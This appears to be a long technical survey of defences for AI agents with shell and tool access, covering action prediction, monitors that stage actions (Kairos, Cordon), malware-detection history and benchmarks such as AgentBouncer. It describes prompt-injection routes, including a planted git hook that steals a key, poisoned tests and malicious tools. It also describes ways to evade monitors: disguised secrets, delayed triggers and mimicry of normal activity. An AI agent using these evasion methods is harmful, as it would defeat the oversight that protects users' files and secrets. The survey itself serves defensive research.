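A language model can predict the effects of any command, even one that has no dry-run mode. ToolEmu (2023) tested agents this way, using GPT-4 to simulate the responses of 311 tools in 144 test cases so that no real tool had to run. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a test took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox, but human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found as real risks.

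Newer work tries to make simulations more faithful and to measure how faithful they are. *MCP-Persona* (2026) writes its simulated tools as code. It compared 14 of them with 50 recorded interactions with the real office application Lark, half of which had failed. The simulated tools reproduced the server's specific error messages, while a baseline gave generic ones. *EnvSimBench* (2026) scores language models as simulators by checking each predicted result against one computed by a program. Developers also train models, called world models, specifically to predict what an action will do. One of them, Qwen-AgentWorld (June 2026), covers seven kinds of environment, including the terminal.

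Several systems now use predictions to check an agent's actions as it works. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a desktop computer, and *SeerGuard* (2026) does it for agents that operate a phone. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four models. It compared agents that received no predictions, agents that received them as advice, and agents that had to revise any action the prediction flagged as unsafe.

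On digital workflows, compulsory revision raised the score for following safety rules by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. When the predictions were only advice, two of the four models scored lower than with no predictions. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one model and fell for three under compulsory revision. Compulsory revision used 6.3 times as many tokens on the digital workflows.

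The predictions became less reliable the further ahead they went. Their overall accuracy was also misleading. Most actions are harmless, so a model can score well while missing many of the dangerous ones. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gain remained. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from making the agent reconsider, whether or not the prediction is right.

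*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model's predictions differ from what a real machine does. In one example, a script cleans up a folder whose location is stored in a variable. Servers that build software normally set this variable, so the model predicts a harmless clean-up. On the developer's machine the variable is empty, and the script deletes system programs instead.

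Other errors are harder to avoid. No method can predict how long every program will run, because none can predict whether every program will stop. Some results depend on chance or on which of several processes finishes first, but the model predicts only one outcome. Programs also gain options after the model is trained. On a benchmark built around these weaknesses, the models mispredicted up to 95% of cases in some categories.

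*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out a further risk when an agent uses predictions to choose between actions. The agent will tend to pick the action with the best predicted outcome, which may be the one whose outcome the model overestimates most. Wu and colleagues' approver had the opposite problem. Its predictions were uncertain, so it also refused most of the safe commands. It therefore makes sense to look more closely at an action when the model predicts harm, but not to skip other checks when it predicts none.

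### What a monitor gains by waiting

Running the real command avoids this guesswork, but its effects must be held back until someone has judged them. Two theoretical results show what holding them back makes possible.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most reference monitors work this way. Schneider showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. Once a run has broken such a rule, nothing it does later can make up for it. In symbols, if a run σ breaks a safety property P, then:

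∃σ′ ≼ σ : ∀τ ≽ σ′ : ¬P(τ)

This means σ has some finite beginning σ′ such that every run τ that starts with σ′ also breaks P. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send anything after reading a file. If the program tries to send, read and send again, the monitor allows the first two steps and stops the third. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file.

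Many sensible rules have a different form. Suppose an agent may edit a server's settings, but only if it also records the edit in a log. Let e stand for the edit and r for the record. The run "e, r" obeys the rule, but "e" alone does not:

| Event | Monitor that can only allow or stop | Monitor that can hold actions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts e | Has to allow it, though r may never follow, or stop it, though r may be next | Holds e, so the settings stay as they were |
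| The agent then attempts r | Can allow r only if it has already taken the risk of allowing e | Releases e and r |
| The agent ends without r | An unrecorded edit remains if the monitor allowed e | Discards e |

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that a monitor that can hold actions and release them later can enforce strictly more rules than one that cannot. It can enforce "renewal properties", provided that software can check whether a finite run obeys the rule and that doing nothing is allowed. Under a renewal property, an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. A valid endless run therefore keeps reaching points where the monitor can safely release everything it holds. Renewal properties include all safety properties, as well as rules that require actions to come in complete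 transactions.

The monitor still cannot enforce some rules. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the previous one. At least one file is then open at any moment, so the monitor can never release the actions it holds, even though the program never breaks the rule.

Schneider also described a problem with rules about information flow. A single run can't show whether a secret influenced a message, because that depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. Monitors such as Tether therefore enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless work.

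### A planted hook in Kairos

Kairos, a monitor published in October 2026, applies the idea of holding actions to AI agents. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a code repository for a user called Alice. The agent follows an online guide written by an attacker, Eve, which tells readers to install a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs each time someone commits changes. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so refusing every hook would disrupt ordinary work, but accepting this one would leave Eve's script in the repository.

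Kairos handles the hook as follows:

1. The agent works in a microVM. Its view of the project combines Alice's real files, which are read-only, with an upper layer that stores every change. The hook goes into the upper layer, so the agent can use it while Alice's files stay the same.
2. Kairos compares the change with a policy that Alice, or whoever runs the monitor, has written. The hook comes from a source that the policy doesn't list as trusted, so Kairos postpones the decision.
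3. The agent carries on and commits its work, which runs the hook inside the microVM.
4. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to Eve. All traffic has to pass through a proxy that decrypts it, and Kairos refuses the request there under the policy.
5. A separate language model, or a person, now decides about the hook. The attempted theft is part of the evidence, so the hook is discarded, and Kairos tells the agent that the change didn't take effect.

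The hook could have been harmless when the agent wrote it, but it had tried to steal a key by the time Kairos needed a decision.

The policy settles most actions without a model. Kairos refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids, such as deleting a repository's history. It releases an action at once if two conditions hold:

- x ∈ T for every value x that steers the action, such as a recipient, a web address or a command. T is the set of values that came from trusted sources, which can include the user's request.
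- ℓ ≤ c, where ℓ is the sensitivity of the data in the action and c is the highest level its destination may receive.

Kairos therefore immediately allows a request that carries public data to an address in Alice's instructions, but postpones the same request if the address came from an email. It counts a value as being in T only if it finds an exact match, ignoring capitalization and spaces, so an agent that deliberately disguises a secret can get past the second condition. Hempel and colleagues guarantee only that nothing leaves without a decision, and that decision may be wrong.

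Kairos holds file changes by staging them in the upper layer. It keeps requests that would change something on a server at the proxy and gives the agent a stand-in reply that reports success. The prototype can keep only one group of held actions open at a time, so another action that needs holding forces a decision on the current group, sometimes before any useful evidence has appeared.

### How well Kairos performed

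Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the model that makes the postponed decisions. The test had 97 user tasks and 629 attempted injections:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Repeating the user's task after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% | 63.7% |
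| Injection detector | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos, refusing everything it would postpone | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

CaMeL stopped slightly more attacks than Kairos but completed fewer than half as many tasks. Refusing every unclear action, as the strict version of Kairos does, made no measurable difference to security, so the policy was already stopping the attacks. Postponing those actions and letting a model judge them doubled the number of completed tasks. When there was no attack, the policy released 83% of actions directly, and the model wrongly refused only one of the rest.

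Progent did worse here than in Shi and colleagues' own experiments, which used a different agent model. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

In another benchmark, an attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 8.8% of these attacks succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent and 7.7% against Progent. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the judging model treated the document's instructions as the user's. The attacker learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. An attacker who knew how Kairos works would probably succeed more often.

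All these benchmarks use simulated tools that exist only in the test program's memory. They have no files to stage or traffic to intercept, so the researchers built an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for Kairos. The policy could then refer to the tool's name, whether its effect was reversible, and which argument contained the destination. At the real boundary, Kairos receives only file operations and network requests, which reveal less about an action's purpose. The figures therefore measure how well Kairos decides with clear information and may overstate how well it would do in a real microVM. However, Hempel and colleagues measured speed at the real boundary, where Kairos added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each request.

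Holding actions can also disrupt the agent's work. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos reduced attack success to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% reported for an undefended agent. Later steps often needed the real result of an action that Kairos was still holding. The completion rate was 90% of normal for tasks that continued past one held action and 62% of normal for those that continued past two or more.

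### Transactions in Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a similar system in June. The system treats a whole task as one transaction. It applies file changes to a private copy, holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox, and records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. It then checks everything together and either commits the transaction or discards it.

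In one example, an agent investigates a server failure. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable on its own, and a filter that searches the message for the key may find nothing if the summary has reworded it. Cordon records that the message drew on the summary and the summary drew on the logs, so it blocks the message unless the channel is allowed to receive secrets. As with Tether's labels, this could also block a summary that leaves the key out.

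Cordon also detects the effects of scripts. In another case, an agent runs a helper command that looks routine but adds a line to a file controlling remote logins. Cordon runs the command on a copy of the project, finds the change and discards it.

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 risky workflows, each of which caused harm when the agent ran unsupervised. Cordon stopped all 45 before any harm took effect, while imitations of existing defences stopped 14. The comparison favours Cordon because the workflows focus on harm that appears only across several steps. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one benchmark, and 100% in both cases on another).

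Cordon intercepts actions inside the harness, so it receives each tool's name and arguments. But every harness needs its own wrapper, and someone has to declare what each tool reads, writes and sends. Cordon either blocks undeclared tools or records that they fall outside its protection. Kairos intercepts actions from outside the microVM and needs no changes to the agent, so it can control closed-source agents and any program they start.

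To save time, Cordon leaves some folders that change often out of its snapshots, including `.git`, where Git normally keeps its hooks. The prototype might therefore miss the planted hook in Alice's repository. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can also capture a command's file changes and then list, apply or discard them.

### Undoing changes afterwards

An operator can also let the agent change the real files, then reverse the changes if something goes wrong. Many developers already do this with Git, but Git records only part of what a command can change.

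Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five scripted failures, with three trials of each. After Git's ordinary restore and reset commands, a median of 73 differences remained, mostly because these commands ignore new files that Git wasn't tracking. None of the 15 trials could continue correctly. After adding a command that deletes such files, 12 could. The other three failed because Git had not restored the files' permissions. Cordon discarded its private copy in about 4 milliseconds and passed all 15 trials.

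Even when undo restores everything, other programs can act on a change before someone reverses it. A wrong setting on a live server affects users immediately, and a backup job may copy damaged files over good ones. Staging avoids this because nothing outside the copy changes until someone decides to apply the changes.

Neither method removes the cause of the damage if that cause was there before the run. The poisoned test was already in the developer's repository, so discarding the run's changes would bring back her deleted files but leave the planted lines in place for the next run.

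### Actions that can't wait

Holding an action works only if the monitor can convincingly simulate it for the program. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that needs a reply to an email. The monitor can't wait for a real reply before deciding whether to send the email. An order to buy shares also has a different effect if it is delayed by an hour. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) therefore separates actions that a monitor can both block and perform from those it can only block, only add or only observe. For example, a monitor may be able to block a payment but not make it later, because it lacks the necessary key.

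A payment or message can wait in an outbox, but once it is released, the operator can only try to make up for it with a refund or a correction. A crash at the wrong moment can leave it unclear whether a payment went out. Cordon resends the payment only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise leaves the case for someone to investigate.

Requests that fetch information are harder to delay, because the agent usually needs the response before it can continue. Such a request can also disclose a secret in its web address. Kairos therefore has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it, without the kind of later evidence that exposed the hook. If the policy doesn't determine the answer, the judging model has to decide from the evidence available so far.

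Kairos can discard files, but it can't reset the model's memory of the conversation, which may still contain the secret and stand-in replies about actions that never took place. The model's provider has also received this material, because Kairos doesn't hold traffic to the provider.

### Harm that appears after the decision

Kairos exposed the planted hook because the agent happened to make a commit while Kairos was still holding the change. If the agent had finished its work without committing, the judging model would have had only the hook's text to examine, and Eve could have made that look harmless. A script could also wait for a certain date or behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. Staging gives harm more time to appear, but the user can't have the finished work until staging ends.

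An operator can use that time better by triggering likely events before accepting the changes. To test a new hook, they could make a commit in the staged copy with a fake key in place and all outside requests held. To test a changed build file, they could build the project.

Whoever makes the final decision can still misread an accurate record. Kairos gives its judging model the untrusted text behind an action because the model needs it as evidence, but an attacker can use that text to influence the verdict. Explicit rules limit the damage because the judging model can't release anything they forbid. Hempel and colleagues left such rules out of their tests so that knowledge of the attacks wouldn't improve the results, but an operator who knows what must never happen should include them.

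A person reviewing the staged changes would see which files the agent deleted and where it tried to send data, which a prompt showing only `pytest` would not reveal. But an agent can change hundreds of files in one task, and people who approve nearly every short prompt may not read a long list carefully. Neither evaluation measured how well people judge staged changes. Cordon's policy limits how many files a task may delete, and Cordon discards a clean-up that exceeds the limit even if every file is inside the permitted folder. This limit can catch a mass deletion that a tired reviewer would approve, but it would not catch the planted test, which deletes only one file.

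## What malware detection shows about each layer

Antivirus companies have faced a similar choice of layers for decades. They can inspect a program's file before it runs, as a text check inspects a command. They can also follow the system calls of a running program, or watch what happens to the user's files. This field has records of far more real attacks than anyone has collected for agents, and its attackers adapt to each new defence. Microsoft alone reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025 (cited in *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026).

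### Inspecting the file

The oldest method relies on signatures, which are short sequences of bytes that each occur in a known malicious file and nowhere else. Analysts look for these sequences, and a scanner blocks any file that contains one. Like a denylist of commands, a list of signatures covers only what someone has already seen. Malware authors can also evade signatures with a packer, which compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it in memory when it starts. The program behaves as before, but most of its original bytes no longer appear in the file.

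In *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, Christodorescu and Jha (2003) tested three commercial scanners on disguised malicious programs and found that simple changes to the code defeated the scanners. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (2005), by Christodorescu and colleagues, describes a partial remedy, a detector that compares what a program's instructions do instead of how they are written. This is an improvement similar to replacing a search for forbidden words with a command parser. The detector recognised variants of known malware and withstood the disguises common at the time.

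Nobody had yet written malware to evade such detectors, so Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) designed a disguise that did, described in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*. Rice's theorem already implied that no inspection of code could be right about every program, and this result showed that an attacker can deliberately produce the hard cases.

### Following system calls

A program whose file has been rewritten still has to make the same requests to the kernel. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) used these requests, called system calls, to detect attacks on standard Unix programs in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They recorded which system calls tended to occur close together while a program worked normally, and treated unfamiliar combinations as a sign of intrusion. The record of normal behaviour appeared stable, and the method detected several common attacks on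 sendmail, which delivers mail, and lpr, which prints documents. In a follow-up, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) recorded normal behaviour both while deliberately exercising a program's functions and during people's everyday use of it.

Many other models of behaviour followed. In *A quantitative study of accuracy in system call-based malware detection*, Canali, Lanzi and colleagues (2012) noted that researchers had reported similarly high detection rates for very different models, but had tested them on limited data and without a common method. They compared more than 200 models and found that more complex models were not reliably more accurate. Designers had to test the models to find out which worked best.

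False alarms were the main obstacle. In *AccessMiner*, Lanzi, Balzarotti and colleagues (2010) recorded 1.5 billion system calls from 242 applications on ten computers people used for their normal work. The applications' behavior varied so much that an unfamiliar sequence of calls was poor evidence of an attack, since it could just as well mean that the user had installed a new program or used an old one in a new way.

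AccessMiner instead models where programs in general read and write. Harmless programs mostly write to their own folders and temporary folders, and they read some system settings without changing them. Malware often alters other programs or the system's settings. With this model, Lanzi and colleagues detected a large share of malware with very few false alarms, and with none after small corrections for gaps in the training data. They based the model on what each program did with a file, not on the access it requested, because programs often request full access and then only read. A policy based on those requests would have allowed too much access.

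The model cannot detect malware that leaves the system's files and settings alone. Lanzi and colleagues give the example of a program that sends spam until the next restart.

Harmful behaviour is hard to recognise from system calls because it can consist entirely of ordinary ones. The poisoned test removes a file, opens another and makes a connection, and many legitimate test suites do all of these. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, reads documents, writes encrypted versions and removes the originals. A backup program may do the same. The two differ in whether the owner wanted the encryption and who holds the key, and the calls show neither.

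Detectors also commonly mistake harmless programs for malware. Saul and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to judge programs from records of their behaviour. It classed one harmless program as malware partly because the program had changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The researchers found the same behaviour in 158 of 7,006 harmless programs.

### Watching the user's files

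Ransomware has to change the victim's files, so a detector can watch the files themselves. CryptoDrop, which Scaife, Carter and colleagues presented in *CryptoLock (and Drop It)* (2016), compares a file before and after a program changes it. Encryption removes the structure that marks a file as a photograph or a spreadsheet, and the new contents look random and don't resemble the old ones. A legitimate program can cause any one of these changes, but a process that causes several of them in file after file probably isn't doing ordinary work, so CryptoDrop stops it.

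CryptoDrop detected every sample in a test on nearly 500 ransomware samples from 14 families (groups of related malware), the news site Threatpost reported. It worked without information about the program or its encryption method. The median loss was only ten files, but CryptoDrop keeps no copies of them. The method also depends on repeated damage, so it would miss the planted lines in the developer's test, which delete one file and copy a key without changing it.

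Continella, Guagnelli and colleagues (2016), in *ShieldFS*, tried to avoid the loss of those first files. They argued that detection alone comes too late for some victims, and that backups leave the most recent files unprotected. As soon as a process looks suspicious, ShieldFS starts saving the original of each file the process changes. If the suspicion proves right, ShieldFS can restore the originals. A mistaken suspicion uses only some storage and time, so the system can act on weak evidence, long before killing the process would be reasonable.

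According to Continella (2017), in slides also titled *ShieldFS*, the researchers recorded about a month of file activity on 11 clean machines, along with the activity of 383 ransomware samples from five families, to learn how ransomware differs from normal use. They report high accuracy even on previously unseen samples and variants. The false alarm results are more credible than those from scripted activity because the recordings of normal use came from real work. However, the ransomware ran in a virtual machine, and neither project tested more than a few hundred samples. Restoring files also does not help a victim whose data the attacker has copied.

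### Familiar and unfamiliar malware

These results suggest a simple ranking in which detection improves with each step from the file towards its effects. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, tested part of it. They collected 67,000 malicious programs, exactly 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 harmless ones. They then trained the same type of model on properties of the files, on behaviour in a sandbox, or on both:

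| What the model used | Score on familiar families | Families recognised without error | Malware caught from unfamiliar families |
|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | 0.957 | 242 of 670 | 81.5% |
| Behaviour | 0.926 | 465 of 670 | 89.8% |
| Both | 0.948 | 450 of 670 | 90.8% |

The score reflects both missed malware and false alarms, and a perfect detector would score 1. On malware families in the training data, inspecting the file worked better than recording behaviour, and combining the two scored slightly lower than inspecting the file alone.

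At least 22% of the samples used a known packer, but families with many packed samples were no harder to recognise from their files. Common packers leave parts of a file unchanged, and a model can find distinctive bytes there. A model can therefore recognise a packed program even when packing stops an analyst from working out what it does. Dambra and colleagues caution that someone could design a packer specifically to defeat such models.

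Behaviour perfectly separated nearly twice as many malware families from harmless software, but did badly on others. Many samples showed only part of their behaviour in the sandbox, for example because a server they relied on no longer existed. These gaps made it harder to assign a sample to its family, but had no significant effect on telling malware from harmless programs.

The order reversed for unfamiliar families, and Saul and colleagues found a similar reversal over time. They trained one detector on file properties and gave another a set of rules about behaviour, both based on samples seen by September 2019. The file-based detector was slightly ahead for the first eight months of tests, but its score fell from about 0.975 at the start to 0.91 after a year, while the rules' score stayed fairly steady. The rules also missed a smaller share of malware from new families in 11 of the 12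 months.

The likely reason is that a routine update to a malicious program can change many properties of its file, while inventing a new way to survive a restart or hide files takes much more work. The behavioural rules failed mostly on samples whose sandbox records were nearly empty because the malware had either detected the sandbox or crashed. Inspecting the file still works in those cases.

File inspection is therefore precise for attacks that resemble known ones, and it can finish before anything runs. Monitoring behaviour is better for detecting new attacks, provided that the program shows its malicious behaviour while being monitored.

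### Behaviour on real machines

Both comparisons used sandbox recordings, but a detector on someone's computer has to work from how programs behave there. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how much that behaviour varies, using records of 7.6 million program runs on 5.4 million computers. An antivirus company had collected the records in 2018 from programs it could not yet classify.

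The number of actions varied far more from run to run for malware than for other software. For half of the malicious programs, runs in the busiest quarter had at least 59 more actions than runs in the quietest quarter. For harmless programs, the figure was 8. The worm Ramnit, for example, creates many mutexes (locks that programs use to coordinate their work) when it tries to gain administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7. It doesn't create them if it already has those rights or runs on another version, so a rule based on these mutexes would miss Ramnit on many computers.

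This variation weakens behavioural rules, but they remain useful. File names from a single run recognised 82% of the same program's runs elsewhere. Names from three machines recognised about 90%, and adding names from more than four machines helped little. When Avllazagaj and colleagues repeated the AccessMiner experiment on their data, they found that the model needed many recordings of harmless programs, and that reducing false alarms meant including obscure programs as well as popular ones.

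Some of the variation is deliberate. Dambra and colleagues cite estimates that 40% to 80% of modern malware uses at least one technique to avoid analysis, such as staying inactive in a sandbox. In *PFUZZER*, Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni (2025) write that such evasive logic is probably the longest-standing challenge for automated analysis. Human analysts still do most of the work of finding behaviour that appears only on certain machines.

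Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the consequences in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. They took three published types of detector and set each to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless programs. The best results were:

| Recordings used for training | Recordings used for testing | Malware caught | After the researchers' improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95% | Not applicable |
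| Sandbox | Users' computers | About 17% | About 22% |
| Users' computers | Users' computers | About 49% | About 52% |

Much of the drop comes from the detector's position in a longer process. According to *FDM* (2026), current products first compare each new file with known signatures. A model on the user's computer then scores the behaviour of files that matched none, and the most suspicious go to the security company's servers for closer analysis. A behavioural detector therefore mainly receives cases that earlier checks could not settle. When Kaya and colleagues matched the mix of malware families in their sandbox tests to that in recordings from users' computers, detection fell from 93% to 63%.

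The harmless programs that reach this stage are also unusually hard to judge. Almost all the Microsoft files in the test were updates to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. These updates make sensitive changes to a computer, and one detector rated them nearly two and a half times as suspicious as the average harmless run.

The detectors also learned false clues from the sandboxes. In one sandbox, file activity connected with Spotify appeared in 3% of the samples, all of them malicious, but on users' computers it appeared only with harmless programs. The detectors also treated very short recordings as a sign of malware, because malware that detects a sandbox often stops early. That clue is missing on a real computer, where the malware keeps running.

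When most programs are harmless, even a 1% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. The test on users' computers included about 400 malicious and 8,100 harmless programs. At that rate, a detector that catches 17% of the malware would find about 70 malicious programs and raise about 80 false alarms. One that catches 49% would find nearly 200, with the same number of false alarms. All the malicious programs had already got past the company's earlier defences, so even the weaker detector would add some protection, but neither is accurate enough to be used alone.

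None of these studies put CryptoDrop or ShieldFS through an equally hard test. Their signals should vary less between computers, because ransomware has to encrypt files wherever it runs. But their near-perfect results come from laboratory tests, and sandbox-trained detectors that caught about 95% of malware in the same kind of test caught about 17% on users' computers.

### Imitating normal use

An attacker who can't hide an action from a behavioural detector can try to make it look ordinary. *Whetstones* (2026) examines how malware and a detector adapt to each other. The detector compares activity with a record of normal use in eight respects, including timing. An attacker who matched normal use in all eight would be undetectable, and one who took only one action an hour might also stay below the alarm threshold.

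These limits also appear in practice. One public benchmark includes an attack by a team of security testers who worked slowly and acted much like ordinary users. The detector caught only 22% to 42% of it. Imitating ordinary users also restricts attackers, because they have to reach their goal using only the actions those users take, and at the same pace.

How much protection this gives depends on the attacker's goal. Encrypting a whole disk at the speed of ordinary editing could take months, and the victim would probably notice. Having to look normal barely limits the planted lines in the developer's test, because they need only one deletion and one short message, and test suites routinely delete files and open connections.

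The record of normal use also has to change as people install updates and take on new work. In a test on seven virtual machines with three types of work, the detector kept false alarms below 1%, but scripts simulated that work, and real users vary more.

### From malware to agents

An agent can write the same deletion in many ways with almost no effort, just as a malware author can repack a file. For both, it is harder to change the behaviour and still do the harm. But malware detection also shows that a layer that is hard to deceive can still miss most attacks, because the harmful behaviour may not appear during the test or may look like someone's ordinary work.

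A clean trial run is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe. Limits that apply during the real run avoid this weakness because they don't depend on predicting what the code will do.

Kaya and colleagues' results also suggest that if a system-call monitor for an agent runs behind a text check, it should be tested on the commands that the text check approved, along with the harmless commands that look most suspicious. A monitor that scores well on a general collection of attacks may do much worse on these commands.

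Saul and colleagues describe a way to reduce false alarms when a language model judges whether programs are malware. Using records of program behaviour, Gemini caught 96% of malware but also flagged 8.8% of harmless programs. The researchers then had it write a rule for each behaviour it flagged as suspicious, tested the rules on harmless programs, and discarded any that raised a false alarm. Of 13,998 rules, 8,648 passed this and the other quality checks. Without further use of the model, these rules caught 94.2% of malware in later months and flagged 1.6% of harmless programs. An operator who keeps records of harmless agent runs could test proposed rules in the same way before enforcing them.

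Agents may adapt faster than malware authors. Saul and colleagues cite research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and revise them until no scanner detects them. An agent whose action is refused can try another within seconds, during the same task. However, an operator can limit the number of attempts, which an antivirus company can't do when attackers test malware on their own computers.

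The operator's biggest advantage is knowing the task. An antivirus company has to decide whether an unknown program is malicious without knowing why someone is running it. The developer knows that she asked for a test run, and that a test run has no reason to access her home directory. AccessMiner had to infer from weeks of recordings where programs normally write, but she can state where the tests may write and have the kernel enforce that limit, without having to determine whether the tests are malicious.

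Recognising abnormal behaviour is harder with agents. Sendmail does much the same job every day, so Forrest and colleagues could describe its normal behaviour with short patterns of system calls. A coding agent installs packages, compiles programs, starts shells and deletes files, in combinations that change with each request. It also writes new programs, which have no record of normal behaviour. Even the 242 ordinary applications in the AccessMiner study were too varied for models based on call sequences.

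Security software for company computers has long treated certain combinations of actions as warnings, such as a document editor starting a shell. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding agents that employees run without permission, considers whether agents can be recognised by a similar combination, since they keep a connection to a remote service and run commands between messages. It argues that behavioural detection is not enough even to find agents. Deciding whether an agent is doing harm is harder still, because harmful and helpful agents both behave this way.

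Scanning the agent's own files helps little, because the same harness and model carry out both harmless and harmful tasks. Scanning can still catch known malware in the packages and scripts that the agent downloads.

How hard it is to use normal behaviour as a baseline depends on the agent's job. An agent that only resolves calendar conflicts with three tools is more like sendmail than a coding agent, and a record of its usual calls could stay useful for a long time. If an agent with a shell suddenly behaves differently, the user may just have asked for something new.

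## Testing the layers on the same attacks and combining them

Malware detectors did far worse on users' computers than in sandboxes, so a detection rate means little without knowing the test conditions. The rates reported for agents also come from different attacks, models and definitions of success. Comparing layers requires testing them against the same attacks while the agent does the same work. Two research groups have done this for agents with shell access, and an operator can copy their methods on a small scale.

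### How to test a check

The developer can test her set-up with harmless stand-ins. She puts a worthless file in her home directory, replaces the cloud key with a fake one and runs her own server in place of the stranger's. Then she gives the agent a real bug to fix while something tries to delete the file and send the key.

1. She runs the attack without any check. If the file survives, the agent never attempted the deletion, and its survival in later runs would prove nothing.
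2. She varies the route. The same deletion can come from a direct command, a script, a test file or a tool that does more than its description admits.
3. She looks for the effect itself instead of relying on the check's log: whether the file is gone, and whether her server received any part of the key.
4. She repeats the work without an attack, using tasks with a known correct result. She counts the harmless calls that the check refused and, separately, those that failed as a result, because many programs carry on after a refusal.

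The last step matters because a check can stop an attack by stopping the agent's harmless work too. When Joos and Pradel tested Llama Guard against their malicious patch validator, Llama Guard refused 31 of 39 harmless calls. The file survived only because those refusals kept the agent from getting as far as using the validator.

Recording an agent's runs once and applying a check to the recordings takes less work than rerunning the agent, but it biases the results. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) explains that replay overstates security, since a live agent might find a way around a refusal, and understates usefulness, since the agent might finish the task another way. The comparison of Tether with auto mode used recordings, so its results may be biased in the same ways.

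Testing with fixed attacks also makes a check look stronger than it is. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment in which attacks tailored to eight defences succeeded more than half the time. Models show a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 5% to 6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

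### The same attack by four routes

Joos and Pradel built their 340 attacks from 85 goals, such as overwriting cloud credentials, deleting a system file or giving an outsider remote control of the machine. Each goal reached the agent by four routes:

- an instruction added to the task description;
- a tool that did its advertised job and silently ran the attack as well;
- a script already on the machine, which the task description presented as a compulsory check;
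- code in the project that ran with the tests.

Meanwhile, the agent worked on a real bug from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose hidden tests determine whether a fix works. All the targets were decoy files and servers that the researchers controlled.

Their own system, AgentBouncer, has the kernel pause each call that touches files, processes or the network. It reduces the call to an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. It then looks for an answer in four places:

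1. an earlier decision on exactly the same request in this run;
2. a preset list of 60 permissions, covering things that almost any program needs, such as system libraries;
3. a permission that the model has already extended to a whole folder or group of web addresses;
4. the model itself, which judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe.

The model refuses unsafe requests, however necessary they seem, and allows safe ones that the task clearly needs. Between these extremes, the less obvious the need, the more certain the model must be that the request is safe. A refused call fails with an ordinary permission error, and the agent receives a list of refusals along with the tool's output.

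The first three steps make the method practical by leaving few decisions to the model. Tasks without an attack produced an average of 28,167 decisions each, of which the model made 7.8. Sending all of them to the model would have taken about 25 hours and cost about $13 per task. With the first three steps, AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and less than half a cent to a task that otherwise took about a minute.

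The researchers ran five other defences on the same attacks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded: malicious tool | Attacks that succeeded: poisoned tests | Attacks that succeeded: all routes | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules on command text | 89.41% | 20.00% | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| Llama Guard on the initial prompt | 100.00% | 98.82% | 84.12% | 75.29% |
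| Llama Guard on each tool call | 12.94% | 17.65% | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| Drift, which compares calls with a plan | 100.00% | 100.00% | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| AgentSentinel, a monitor of system events | 50.59% | 42.35% | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 7.06% | 7.06% | 10.59% | 72.94% |

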